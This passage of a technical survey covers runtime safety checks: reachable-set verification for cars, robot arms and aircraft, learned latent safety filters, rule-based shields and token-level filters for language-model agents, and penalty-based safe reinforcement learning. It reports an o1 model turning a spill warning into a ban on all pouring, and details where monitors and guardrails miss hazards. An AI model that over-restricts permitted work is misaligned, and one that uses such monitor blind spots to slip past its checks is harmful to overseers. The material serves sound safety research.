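*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) shows how to keep the guarantee without bounding the network's error. The network outputs a whole sequence of inputs, and a program simulates it to check that the trajectory satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. If the sequence fails, the controller uses the remainder of the last valid plan. The method replaces a planning controller, but the same check would work for a filter. It requires only one network evaluation and one simulation, so its running time is much easier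 to bound than a solver's. If the model is exact, a badly trained network could not make the machine unsafe, but it would make the machine fall back on old plans more often.

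## Checking a fail-safe trajectory with reachable sets during motion

A stored plan is a safe fallback only if the machine can follow it closely and nothing moves into its path. Neither is certain on a road, because potholes and gusts push a car off its line and other drivers may move unpredictably. Engineers can handle both problems with *reachable sets*, which enclose every position the car and the other road users could occupy at each moment. If the car's set never overlaps anyone else's at the same moment, the plan is safe for every motion the models allow.

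### One planning cycle

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, describe a cycle that a car repeats as it drives:

1. A planner proposes the next stretch of driving. It can be any program, including a learned one.
2. The car attaches a manoeuvre that ends with a stop in a safe place.
3. A checker computes where the car could be in each short time interval, and where everyone else could be.
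4. If the sets never overlap and the car stays on the road, the checker approves the plan. Otherwise, the car continues with the last approved plan, which also ends in a stop.

Each new plan branches off the approved one at the point the car will have reached when the check is due to finish. Suppose the approved plan is to drive on for three seconds and then brake, and each check is allowed one second. A check that starts now tests a plan that branches off in one second. If that plan fails, the car stays on the approved one, and there is time to check two more plans before the braking begins. If the result comes late, the car has already passed the branching point, so it discards the result and stays on the approved plan.

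A missed deadline is therefore safe, and the car loses only some progress. The tracking controller that keeps the car on the approved plan still has to run on time, but it needs very little computation. The proof is the same induction as for the stored plan of a predictive safety filter, with a standstill as the base case. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same rule for cars whose view is partly blocked, and calls the two parts a "hopeful" plan and a safe fallback.

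The old plan is safe only against events that its prediction included. If a child runs into the road and the model excluded that possibility, the car needs a new plan quickly, and checking it too late can lead to a collision. Althoff and Dolan estimate that the car would need a result within about 0.1 seconds.

The planner in Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* looks for the last point on the intended path from which the car can still avoid a collision, and plans the escape manoeuvre from there. It tries braking first, and tries swerving into another lane only if braking isn't enough.

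### Predicting other road users

The simplest prediction assumes only a limit on acceleration. If a car can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction, then after $t$ seconds it is somewhere in a circle of radius $\tfrac12at^2$, whose centre moves at the car's initial velocity. At 7 m/s², the radius is 3.5 metres after one second and 14 metres after two. The car's length and width must be added to get the area it could occupy.

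A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so an oncoming car could be in the wrong lane within a second. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that a car that allowed for every physically possible motion of other road users could not pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road. If it considered only their most likely motions, it could hit someone who did something else. Koschi therefore predicts every motion that traffic rules permit, including emergency braking and sudden lane changes. This gives *legal safety*, meaning the car never causes a collision as long as others obey the rules.

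Althoff and Dolan compute two sets for each vehicle, one that bounds its motion along the lane and one that bounds its motion sideways. Each contains every permitted motion, so their overlap does too. Leaving out a traffic rule only enlarges the sets, so an incomplete list of rules makes the check more cautious without making it unsafe. When the sensors detect that a driver is breaking a rule, the checker stops assuming that this driver will obey it. Koschi's method assumes that undetected road users may be in areas the sensors can't see.

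### Adding up arrows

The car's own set has more variables, such as heading, rotation rate and wheel angle, so it takes more computation. Althoff and Dolan represent it by a *zonotope*, a centre $c$ plus a list of arrows $g_1,\dots,g_p$ called generators:

$$Z=\Big\{c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\alpha_i g_i:\ -1\le\alpha_i\le1\Big\}.$$

With two generators in the plane, this is a parallelogram, and each additional generator can add another pair of parallel sides.

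Suppose a car's position is known to within 0.2 metres and its speed, 10 m/s, to within 0.4 m/s. The zonotope has centre (0, 10) and generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4). Over half a second, the position grows by half the speed, so the program multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre moves to (5, 10), and the generators become (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). Suppose the actual acceleration can also differ from the command by up to 0.4 m/s², and this error is constant during each step. It can shift the position by up to 0.05 metres and the speed by up to 0.2 m/s, so the program appends the generator (0.05, 0.2). To find the range of positions, it adds the generators' first entries: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. The car is therefore between 4.55 and 5.45 metres from its starting point.

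The next step works the same way. The centre moves to (10, 10), the generators are (0.2, 0), (0.4, 0.4), (0.15, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.2), and both position and speed are now uncertain by 0.8.

These sets cover only the end of each step, but a collision could happen in between. Althoff and Dolan therefore enclose each pair of consecutive sets in a single shape, which they enlarge slightly because the car may follow a curve from one set to the next.

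The list of generators grows with every step, here by one, so after 100 steps there would be 102. The program has to shorten the list by replacing some generators with a box that contains everything they could produce. Replacing all four generators above would leave (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). This box includes a car 0.8 metres ahead and 0.8 m/s too slow, although in the original set any car that far ahead is also too fast. If a controller slows the car by 1 m/s for every metre it is ahead, the original set gives a speed error of at most 0.4 m/s, while the box gives up to 1.6 m/s. Programs therefore usually replace only the shortest generators.

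### The cost compared with a grid

With $n$ variables and $p$ generators, multiplying the generators by the matrix takes $n^2p$ multiplications. The number of generators per variable, $p/n$, is called the *order*. At a fixed order, the number of multiplications grows as $n^3$.

Althoff and Dolan modelled a car with seven variables and used zonotopes of order 200, so each set has up to 1,400 generators. One step takes about 69,000 multiplications, and the generators fit into 80 kilobytes. A grid with 100 values per variable would have 10¹⁴ cells. With 14 variables, the zonotope would need eight times as many multiplications and the grid 10¹⁴ times as many cells. However, the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives the safe set for all states, whereas the zonotope checks one plan from one starting region and must be recomputed for the next plan.

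The matrix step is exact only for linear dynamics, and a car's are nonlinear. The program therefore linearises the equations along the plan and adds a set that contains every possible linearisation error. The size of this error depends on the reachable set, which in turn depends on the error, so Althoff and Dolan start with a guess. They enlarge the error from the previous time interval by a factor of 1.8, compute the reachable set, and check that the actual error is within the guess. If it isn't, the program rejects the plan rather than retrying with a larger guess, because retries would make it impossible to know in advance how long the check would take.

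### Tests on cars

Althoff and Dolan tested the method on a Cadillac SRX that changed lanes twice at 7.5 m/s. It drove the manoeuvre 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the other vehicles were simulated. When one of these vehicles left its lane, the checker dropped the assumption that it would stay there and verified that the car could stop before the vehicle could reach it.

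The check took 4.2 seconds on a laptop for a 7.5-second manoeuvre. A new plan therefore has to branch off at least 4.2 seconds ahead, which is about 32 metres at that speed. Althoff and Dolan planned to store a few prechecked evasive manoeuvres so that the vehicle could react faster.

The proof also depends on how well the models cover the real errors. Althoff and Dolan took the bounds for some sensors from the manufacturer's figures, and normally distributed errors exceed these bounds in 0.3 percent of readings. They left validating the disturbance bounds in extensive test drives for future work.

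Pek and Althoff made the check much faster and tested it in 127 drives with a BMW 7-series. In one test, a deliberately malicious planner made the BMW swerve and accelerate at random toward a foam car, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the BMW in front of it. In other tests, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian and around a simulated car that cut in and braked hard.

| Study | Situation | Processor | Computing time |
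|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Dolan | double lane change | laptop, 1.6 GHz | 4.2 s |
| Pek and Althoff | braking for a foam car | i7-6900K at 1.2 GHz | 13 ms |
| Pek and Althoff | swerving around a car that cuts in | i7-6900K at 1.2 GHz | 26 ms |
| Pek and Althoff | swerving around a pedestrian | i7-6900K at 1.2 GHz | 23 ms |
| Pek and Althoff | recorded city traffic | not given | 20.1 ms for prediction and 16.1 ms for planning, on average |

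The newer times don't include computing the car's own reachable set, which was a large part of the older calculation. Pek and Althoff predict sets for the other road users but plan a single trajectory for their own car, using two small quadratic programs, one for speed and one for steering. To account for tracking errors, they suggest enlarging the obstacles or computing the car's reachable set as Althoff and Dolan do, but they don't pursue either option. None of these figures is a worst-case execution time, but this matters less than it does for a barrier-function filter because the car can discard a late result.

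### How often the check fails

If the check failed often, the car would keep stopping. Pek and Althoff measured the failure rate on recordings of a human driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 percent) failed.

By their analysis, 47 of these failures were justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian suddenly entered the road. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 the prediction lacked right-of-way rules, in 14 the solver failed to find a manoeuvre, and the remaining seven came from a single vehicle that drove off the edge of the map. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. The driver had the right of way on most of the route, so the rate could be higher elsewhere.

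In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to urban traffic in simulations based on recorded data. Althoff said in a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2020) that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance. Several academics disagreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker expected low speeds and stop-and-go driving, and John McDermid noted that in one of the paper's figures the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time. The measured rate of 1.6 percent doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it comes from a human driver whom the checker did not control.

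McDermid also warned that a planner and a checker that share sensors can make the same mistake. If the sensors miss a cyclist, neither program can account for the cyclist, however fast it runs.

### Sets computed beforehand

Heß, Althoff and Sattel consider online verification too slow for many robots. They compute reachable sets offline for a collection of short manoeuvres and record which ones can safely follow one another. While the robot moves, it only has to choose a sequence whose stored sets avoid the obstacles.

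The stored sets have to cover every state from which a manoeuvre might start. Dividing each of five variables into ten ranges gives 100,000 starting regions. But a car responds to its steering in the same way at any position and heading, so a program can shift and rotate a stored set to match the car's current position and heading. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for a small race car with five variables. Only the car's speed and one controller variable still need dividing, and five stored sets are enough. A six-variable model of a drone in a vertical plane needs 256.

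Their method also corrects unsafe actions. In the example above, suppose the agent can choose an acceleration of $3\alpha$ m/s², with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. After one second, the position is $10+1.5\alpha$ metres, give or take 0.8. If an obstacle begins at 11 metres, the car avoids it during that second only if $10+1.5\alpha+0.8\le 11$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.13. The method therefore reduces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to 0.4 m/s². The program computes the reachable set once for all actions, then uses it to determine which actions are safe.

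For nonlinear machines, Kochdumper and colleagues use *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1^2$. The set can then be curved and non-convex, so it fits the real motion more closely. But finding the nearest safe action becomes harder. To stay outside an obstacle with four straight sides, the machine has to be beyond at least one of them, and the solver has to choose which. If the obstacle overlaps the reachable set in ten time intervals, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations of choices. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying each one, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of overlaps. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore merge similar constraints, or enclose the curved sets in ordinary zonotopes. Using ordinary zonotopes gives a linear problem that is much faster to solve, but it rules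 out some safe actions.

### Robot arms near people

The planning cycle also works for a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. The arm can usually brake along the path it is already following, so it doesn't have to search for an escape route. The checker approves the next piece of motion only if the arm would be at rest before a hand could reach it. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.25 seconds to stop, the hand can travel half a metre while the arm brakes.

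Koschi calls this *passive safety*, which allows contact only when the machine is standing still. It suits an arm better than a car, although an arm that has stopped can still trap someone against a wall. A six-joint arm has 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. At the same order, multiplying the generators takes about five times as long as it does for the seven-variable car.

### Long horizons and crowded streets

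Reachable sets become less useful over longer time horizons. The linearisation error grows roughly with the square of the set's width, and this error then widens the set further. A good tracking controller can keep the set narrow. Without one, the program can split the set into smaller pieces, but halving it in each of seven variables produces 128 pieces, and halving each piece again in the same way produces 16,384. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes this trade-off between an accurate model and a manageable computation as a major limit.

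In a crowd, the predicted sets can fill all the free space even when the computation is fast enough. Pek and Althoff assume that their car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s², and that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s. From 50 km/h, the car needs 3.8 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian could cover 7.6 metres in that time. If pedestrians could walk in any direction, a car 2.2 metres wide would need a gap of about 17 metres between people on either side of its stopping place. At 18 km/h, the gap shrinks to about 8 metres. With this checker, the car therefore has to drive slowly through a crowd, and it can't move at all if the gaps between people are too narrow for it.

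Assuming that people obey traffic rules shrinks their reachable sets, but the smaller sets are valid only if they do obey. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead estimates during the drive how hard another driver tends to brake, accelerate and steer, and predicts a smaller set from that. The safety proof assumes the driver's actions stay within the estimated range until the next update, so a cautious driver who suddenly swerves could invalidate it.

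### Where stopping is not safe

The induction requires a state in which the machine can remain safe indefinitely, and a standstill doesn't always qualify. Harold Thimbleby made this objection to Pek and colleagues' method, citing a car stopped on a motorway. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision if others don't follow the rules.

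On a motorway, the car can end its plan by following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Pek and Althoff calculate this distance as

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta,$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the car's speed and maximum braking, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. If both drive at 12 m/s, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the car has to stay 18 − 14.4 + 3.6 = 7.2 metres behind. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a language model proposes driving actions, uses a similar final state. Its checker goes through the proposals until one passes, and computes fail-safe plans in parallel that can end with a provably correct cruise control on a motorway.

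A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its plan has to end in something like a holding circle. At 25 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 220 metres across, and one lap takes 28 seconds. In that time, another aircraft at the same speed could travel 700 metres. The positions it could physically reach would soon cover the whole circle, so the check would fail unless air traffic rules kept that space free. The circling aircraft will also eventually run out of fuel, so a plan that covers the entire flight has to include a reachable place to land.

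## Systems without a compact model: camera-based robots and language-model agents

The methods described so far need a state small enough to compute with, a model of how it changes, and a definition of "unsafe" in terms of that state. A robot that acts on camera images usually starts with none of these. Two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels contain 393,216 numbers. Nobody has equations for how those numbers change when a gripper pulls on a soft bag, and there is no simple formula for determining from them whether the contents have spilled.

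An agent built on a language model acts by writing text. Its state is the text so far, and each new token (a word or part of a word) extends it, so the shield's model of the text is exact. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and no formula identifies the harmful ones. If the text orders a bank transfer, the shield's model would also have to cover what happens to the money.

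### Learning the missing parts

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Their *latent safety filter* has four learned parts:

- An encoder turns the camera images into a *latent state*, a shorter list of numbers.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state for a given action. The encoder and the transition model together form a world model.
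- A classifier decides whether a latent state is a failure.
- A value function plays the same role as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and a backup policy supplies the safest actions.

The value function was trained with the discounted reachability update, using only transitions generated by the world model. The latent state in the simulations had 544 dimensions, far too many to compute the value function on a grid.

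The researchers defined "unsafe" by marking the images that showed a spill. The classifier only has to recognise a failure that has already happened, because the value function identifies which earlier states lead to it. In a simulated task with two blocks that must not fall over, the value function flagged the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when they were down.

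The world model can predict spills only if its training data includes some. That data contained 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag safely and 150 of it spilling the contents. Causing failures to collect data is acceptable when the bag holds sweets, but not when a failure would hurt someone.

At run time the filter encodes the images, predicts one step ahead and evaluates the value function. If the value is too low, the backup policy takes over. The computation doesn't grow with the horizon. The filter ran 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per step.

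Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a controller that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 out of 15 to 4, and in three of those four, only one Skittle spilled. With so few runs, the true spill rate under the filter could plausibly lie between 8 and 55 percent. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

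A barrier function would correct the robot more gradually than a switch to a backup policy, but a classifier that jumps from "safe" to "failure" produces a value function that is too steep for gradual correction. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) train with a smoother measure of failure in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, and report that robots completed their tasks twice as often as they did with switching filters.

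### Why the guarantee stops at the learned model

As with latent shielding, even an exact solution would guarantee safety only inside the world model. The Skittles filter still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but that the transition model had never learned how they move.

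Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When the researchers trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as if failure were unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous error, in which the filter misses a real hazard. The training data for its world model had no examples of a car entering one of two forbidden zones. When the model had to predict such an entry, it placed the car somewhere safe, so the filter did not detect the danger.

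They therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They set the threshold using *conformal prediction*, which calculates it from held-out recordings. This limits false alarms by guaranteeing that the filter classifies most familiar transitions as familiar, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar ones, because the researchers have no examples of those to calibrate on.

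*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with the latent state that follows. When recent errors are larger, the filter allows for a wider set of possible states, and it chooses its action based on the worst of them. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also uses measured prediction errors. It puts a margin around planned paths so that the actual latent state falls within the margin with a chosen probability.

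Neither method can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose latent model makes no errors and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only the latent state can detect this. A guarantee is possible if the discarded part of the motion decays on its own, but it requires one margin for errors in the latent model and another for differences in safety between states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

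*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the effect in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. The block appeared in the camera images, but an encoder trained to make its own next output predictable could do so without recording it. The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used this encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

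They compared this encoder with two others at the same error level. For each filter, they scored 598 held-out hazardous actions and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest danger score. A new hazardous action of the same kind then has at most an 11 in 599 chance, just under 2 percent, of scoring low enough to pass.

| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
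| World model, no safety labels | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached its goal in 72 percent of runs, but many of the other runs ended in a collision. The second column shows that a low average miss rate does not guarantee a low rate for every type of hazard. The first filter let through about 2 percent of all hazards, as intended, but 15 percent of those caused by the block. The calibration also used random pushes, and a planner's pushes may be harder to judge. The refusal rates depend on the classifier as well as the encoder, since a classifier given the block's exact position still refused 26 percent of safe actions.

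### Recovering a small state from the image

If the rule is only to avoid collisions, a robot can extract the positions of obstacles from its images and use an ordinary barrier function. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter must not treat the object the robot is supposed to touch as an obstacle, so it identifies that object from the network's attention values.

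The filter took 49.3 milliseconds per step on average, and the robot issues a command every 50 milliseconds. Solving the quadratic program took 11.4 milliseconds, and finding the objects, their positions and the target took most of the rest. The network takes about another 30 milliseconds per step, so the robot can keep to that rate only if the network and the filter run at the same time. Even then, with the filter's average so close to the 50-millisecond limit, some steps probably take longer than that.

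Users may want to state other rules in words, such as "don't tip over the cup". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single value function that takes both the written rule and the images as input. The resulting filter reduced violations and partly transferred to rules not used in training. The paper also tests eleven vision-language models as a source of failure labels, since the distance formulas used for collisions don't describe a spilled drink or an unstable stack.

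### Rules for tool calls

Language-model agents affect the world mostly through *tool calls*, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a program. A rule about tool calls can require only a small automaton. For example, "Do not send anything after reading a private file" needs two states, one for before the agent has read such a file and one for after. In the second state, the shield blocks every call that sends something. Ten such rules would have 1,024 combined states, but a program can track each rule separately, using ten bits in total.

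Enforcing this rule doesn't require solving a safety game, because the agent can always refrain from sending. A rule that requires an action, such as cancelling every trial subscription before it renews, is harder to enforce. The cancellation may fail, so the shield might have to prevent the agent from subscribing.

The hard part is deciding whether a file is private and whether a call sends something. A call to an e-mail tool is easy to recognise. But if the agent runs a program it has just written, the shield has to determine what the program does, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever send a file. The agent might also copy private text into a file with a harmless name.

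*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule consists of an event, conditions to check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. It can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or ask the language model to reconsider.

The researchers tested hand-written rules on 750 requests for risky code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 percent. Excluding two categories in which the code didn't contain the requested flaw, the share is 91 percent, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more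 often.

OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of them protected only the files named in the examples. For a household robot, o1 turned a warning about spilling liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. The hand-written rules for this robot prevented every hazardous task in the test but lowered the share of safe tasks completed from 59 to 54 percent.

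Checking the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for code tasks, which lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for robot tasks, which lasted about 10 seconds. The checks are fast because the conditions are simple. One, for instance, compares the web address in a program with a list of trusted sites. Asking a language model or the user takes far longer.

### Filtering text as it appears

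A rule against toxic text has no tool call to attach to, so a filter must judge the text itself. Barrier-style filters use a classifier's score $h$, which is positive for acceptable text, as the barrier function. In discrete steps, the barrier condition is

$$h(\text{text with the next token})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{text so far}),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the next token may lower the score to 0.6 but no further. The filter removes every token that would break this condition.

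Scoring all 100,000 possible tokens would take 100,000 classifier runs for each output token. A filter can score only the most likely candidates, but 50 candidates at a millisecond each would still add 50 milliseconds per output token, or 10 seconds to a 200-token answer, unless the classifier processes them together. *BarrierSteer* (2026) avoids this search by correcting the language model's hidden state, the numbers from which it computes the next token. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of their models usually don't give.

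Finding a valid barrier function, which was the hard part for physical machines, may be easy for text. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a theorem that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost every choice of the language model's weights, provided the filter can add one token in front of the text. But the filter guarantees only that the classifier's score stays positive. If the classifier mistakenly gives a veiled threat a positive score, the filter lets it through.

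The score can also come very close to zero. In the example above, ten tokens that each use the full allowance would lower it from 0.8 to 0.045, where a small classifier error could hide a violation. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require the text to stay a minimum distance from the boundary and prove that it does, under conditions on the language model and the classifier. This margin protects against small errors in the score, but not against a classifier that scores unsafe text as clearly safe.

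### Guardrails that account for consequences

Most guardrails for language models only block outputs. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing can be dangerous, for instance when the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion parameters that applies the reachability update to text. They trained it in a simulator to estimate how close each written action will eventually bring the agent to failure, and to write a safer action when necessary.

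In a driving simulation described entirely in words, ReGuard failed in 18.8 percent of runs when it chose every action itself. A comparable controller with access to the exact position failed in 13.2 percent, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, failed in 59.4 percent. ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor, detecting only 56 percent of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not avoid a failure.

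Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail flagged the danger too late. A shield that looks only one step ahead has the same problem.

ReGuard needs more computation than a simple rule. Reading a 370-token description of the scene takes a model of this size roughly 0.7 trillion operations, or 7 milliseconds on a processor that sustains 100 trillion per second. Writing a full sentence of advice takes longer because the model produces one token at a time. Training is the greater obstacle because it requires a simulator that shows the real consequences of each action. Few such simulators exist for agents that handle e-mail or money.

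In some of these tasks, the text encodes a small state. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on a shopping site where the agent could remove at most five items and had to get the cart under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o. A program that can read the prices could solve this task exactly. With $k$ removals left, the cart can still meet the budget if its total, minus the $k$ highest prices, is below $50. A shield could check this by sorting a short list of prices.

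## When training with penalties is the only practical option

Few safety rules can be enforced just by sorting a list of prices. When engineers can't write a safety model, or can't solve the one they have, they may rely on training alone and lower the agent's reward whenever it does harm. They then have to decide how large the penalty should be for each kind of harm.

### Putting a price on harm

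Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total *cost*, a number that measures harm, such as the steps a robot spends in a forbidden zone. The aim is to find

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a widely used method that moves the limit into the objective:

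$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the *Lagrangian*, and the weight $\lambda$ is its multiplier. For a given $\lambda$, any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise the Lagrangian, because the cost just lowers the reward.

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of harm. Suppose a shortcut earns a drone 5 extra points per flight but causes a crash, counted as 1 unit of harm, on one flight in 1,000. The drone takes the shortcut whenever $\lambda$ is below 5,000. A shield with a risk threshold of zero would block the shortcut however many points it earned.

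Engineers can fix the weight in advance or let the training program adjust it. The simplest adjustment is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\},$$

which raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Because the weight accumulates past violations, it responds late and then overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. Engineers use the same combination, known as PID control, in many industrial controllers.

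Even the right penalty weight may not produce the right policy. Suppose a drone has a fast route with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, and a slow route with a return of 6 and no cost. If the average cost can be at most 25, the best permitted policy takes each route half the time. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the fast route is worth $10-50\lambda$ and the slow route is worth 6, so the optimal policy always takes the fast route when $\lambda$ is below 0.08 and always takes the slow one when it is above. At exactly 0.08, every mixture of the two is equally good, including mixtures that break the limit. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically can therefore keep crossing 0.08 while the drone switches between routes.

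*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar jump in the penalty weight. For a fixed policy, the weight that solves the outer minimisation is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if it is above, even when the cost is known exactly. Adding a quadratic term makes the change gradual, but the penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit.

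### Samples, violations and tuning

Penalty training avoids both synthesizing a shield and checking actions at run time, but it needs a lot of experience. Spoor and colleagues trained each agent for 35 million steps. At 50 actions a second, a real robot would need eight days for one run, so this training usually takes place in simulation.

Finding a good penalty weight multiplies the computation needed for training. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 fixed weights on each of eight simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. They also compared the best fixed weight with two methods that update the weight automatically, at two cost limits per task. With ten runs per setting, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. An engineer with one task would need 250 runs, or about 5,750 core-hours, to repeat the search over fixed weights. Computing the shield for the largest Pac-Man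 maze took five and a half core-hours, although an agent with a shield also needs training.

The search doesn't guarantee a policy within the limit. In 18 of the 48 combinations of task, limit and method that Spoor and colleagues report, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit. This happened in seven of 16 cases with the best fixed weight, four of 16 with the simple update and seven of 16 with the PID update, which they tested with only one setting. Some averages were only slightly over, such as 25.5 against a limit of 25. Costs also varied widely between runs. On one running task with a limit of 25, the PID update's cost averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some runs must have been well above the limit.

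The starting weight also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), the standard method often produces an overcautious policy if the weight starts too high, and prolonged violations or an oscillating cost if it starts too low. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the weight at any point in training may allow an unsafe policy, even if later weights would correct it. The method may therefore be unsuitable when the agent must be safe while it learns.

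### A dangerous policy within the limit

Suppose the limit is an average penalty of 25 per flight, and two drones both meet it with an average of 20. The first damages a hedge on every flight, for a penalty of 20. The second has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting a person on each flight, for a penalty of 10,000, and otherwise does no harm. Over 1,000 flights, the second drone has an 86 percent chance of hitting at least one person, but a test of 100 flights has an 82 percent chance of recording no harm.

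The same difficulty affects the training program. Suppose it estimates the cost from 20 flights at a time and uses the starting weight of 1 and the step size of 0.035 from the experiments of Spoor and colleagues. About 96 percent of these batches contain no collision. Each collision-free batch lowers the weight by 0.875, so two in a row bring it from 1 to zero. A batch with one collision has an average cost of 500 and raises the weight by 16.6, but 19 collision-free batches then bring it back to zero.

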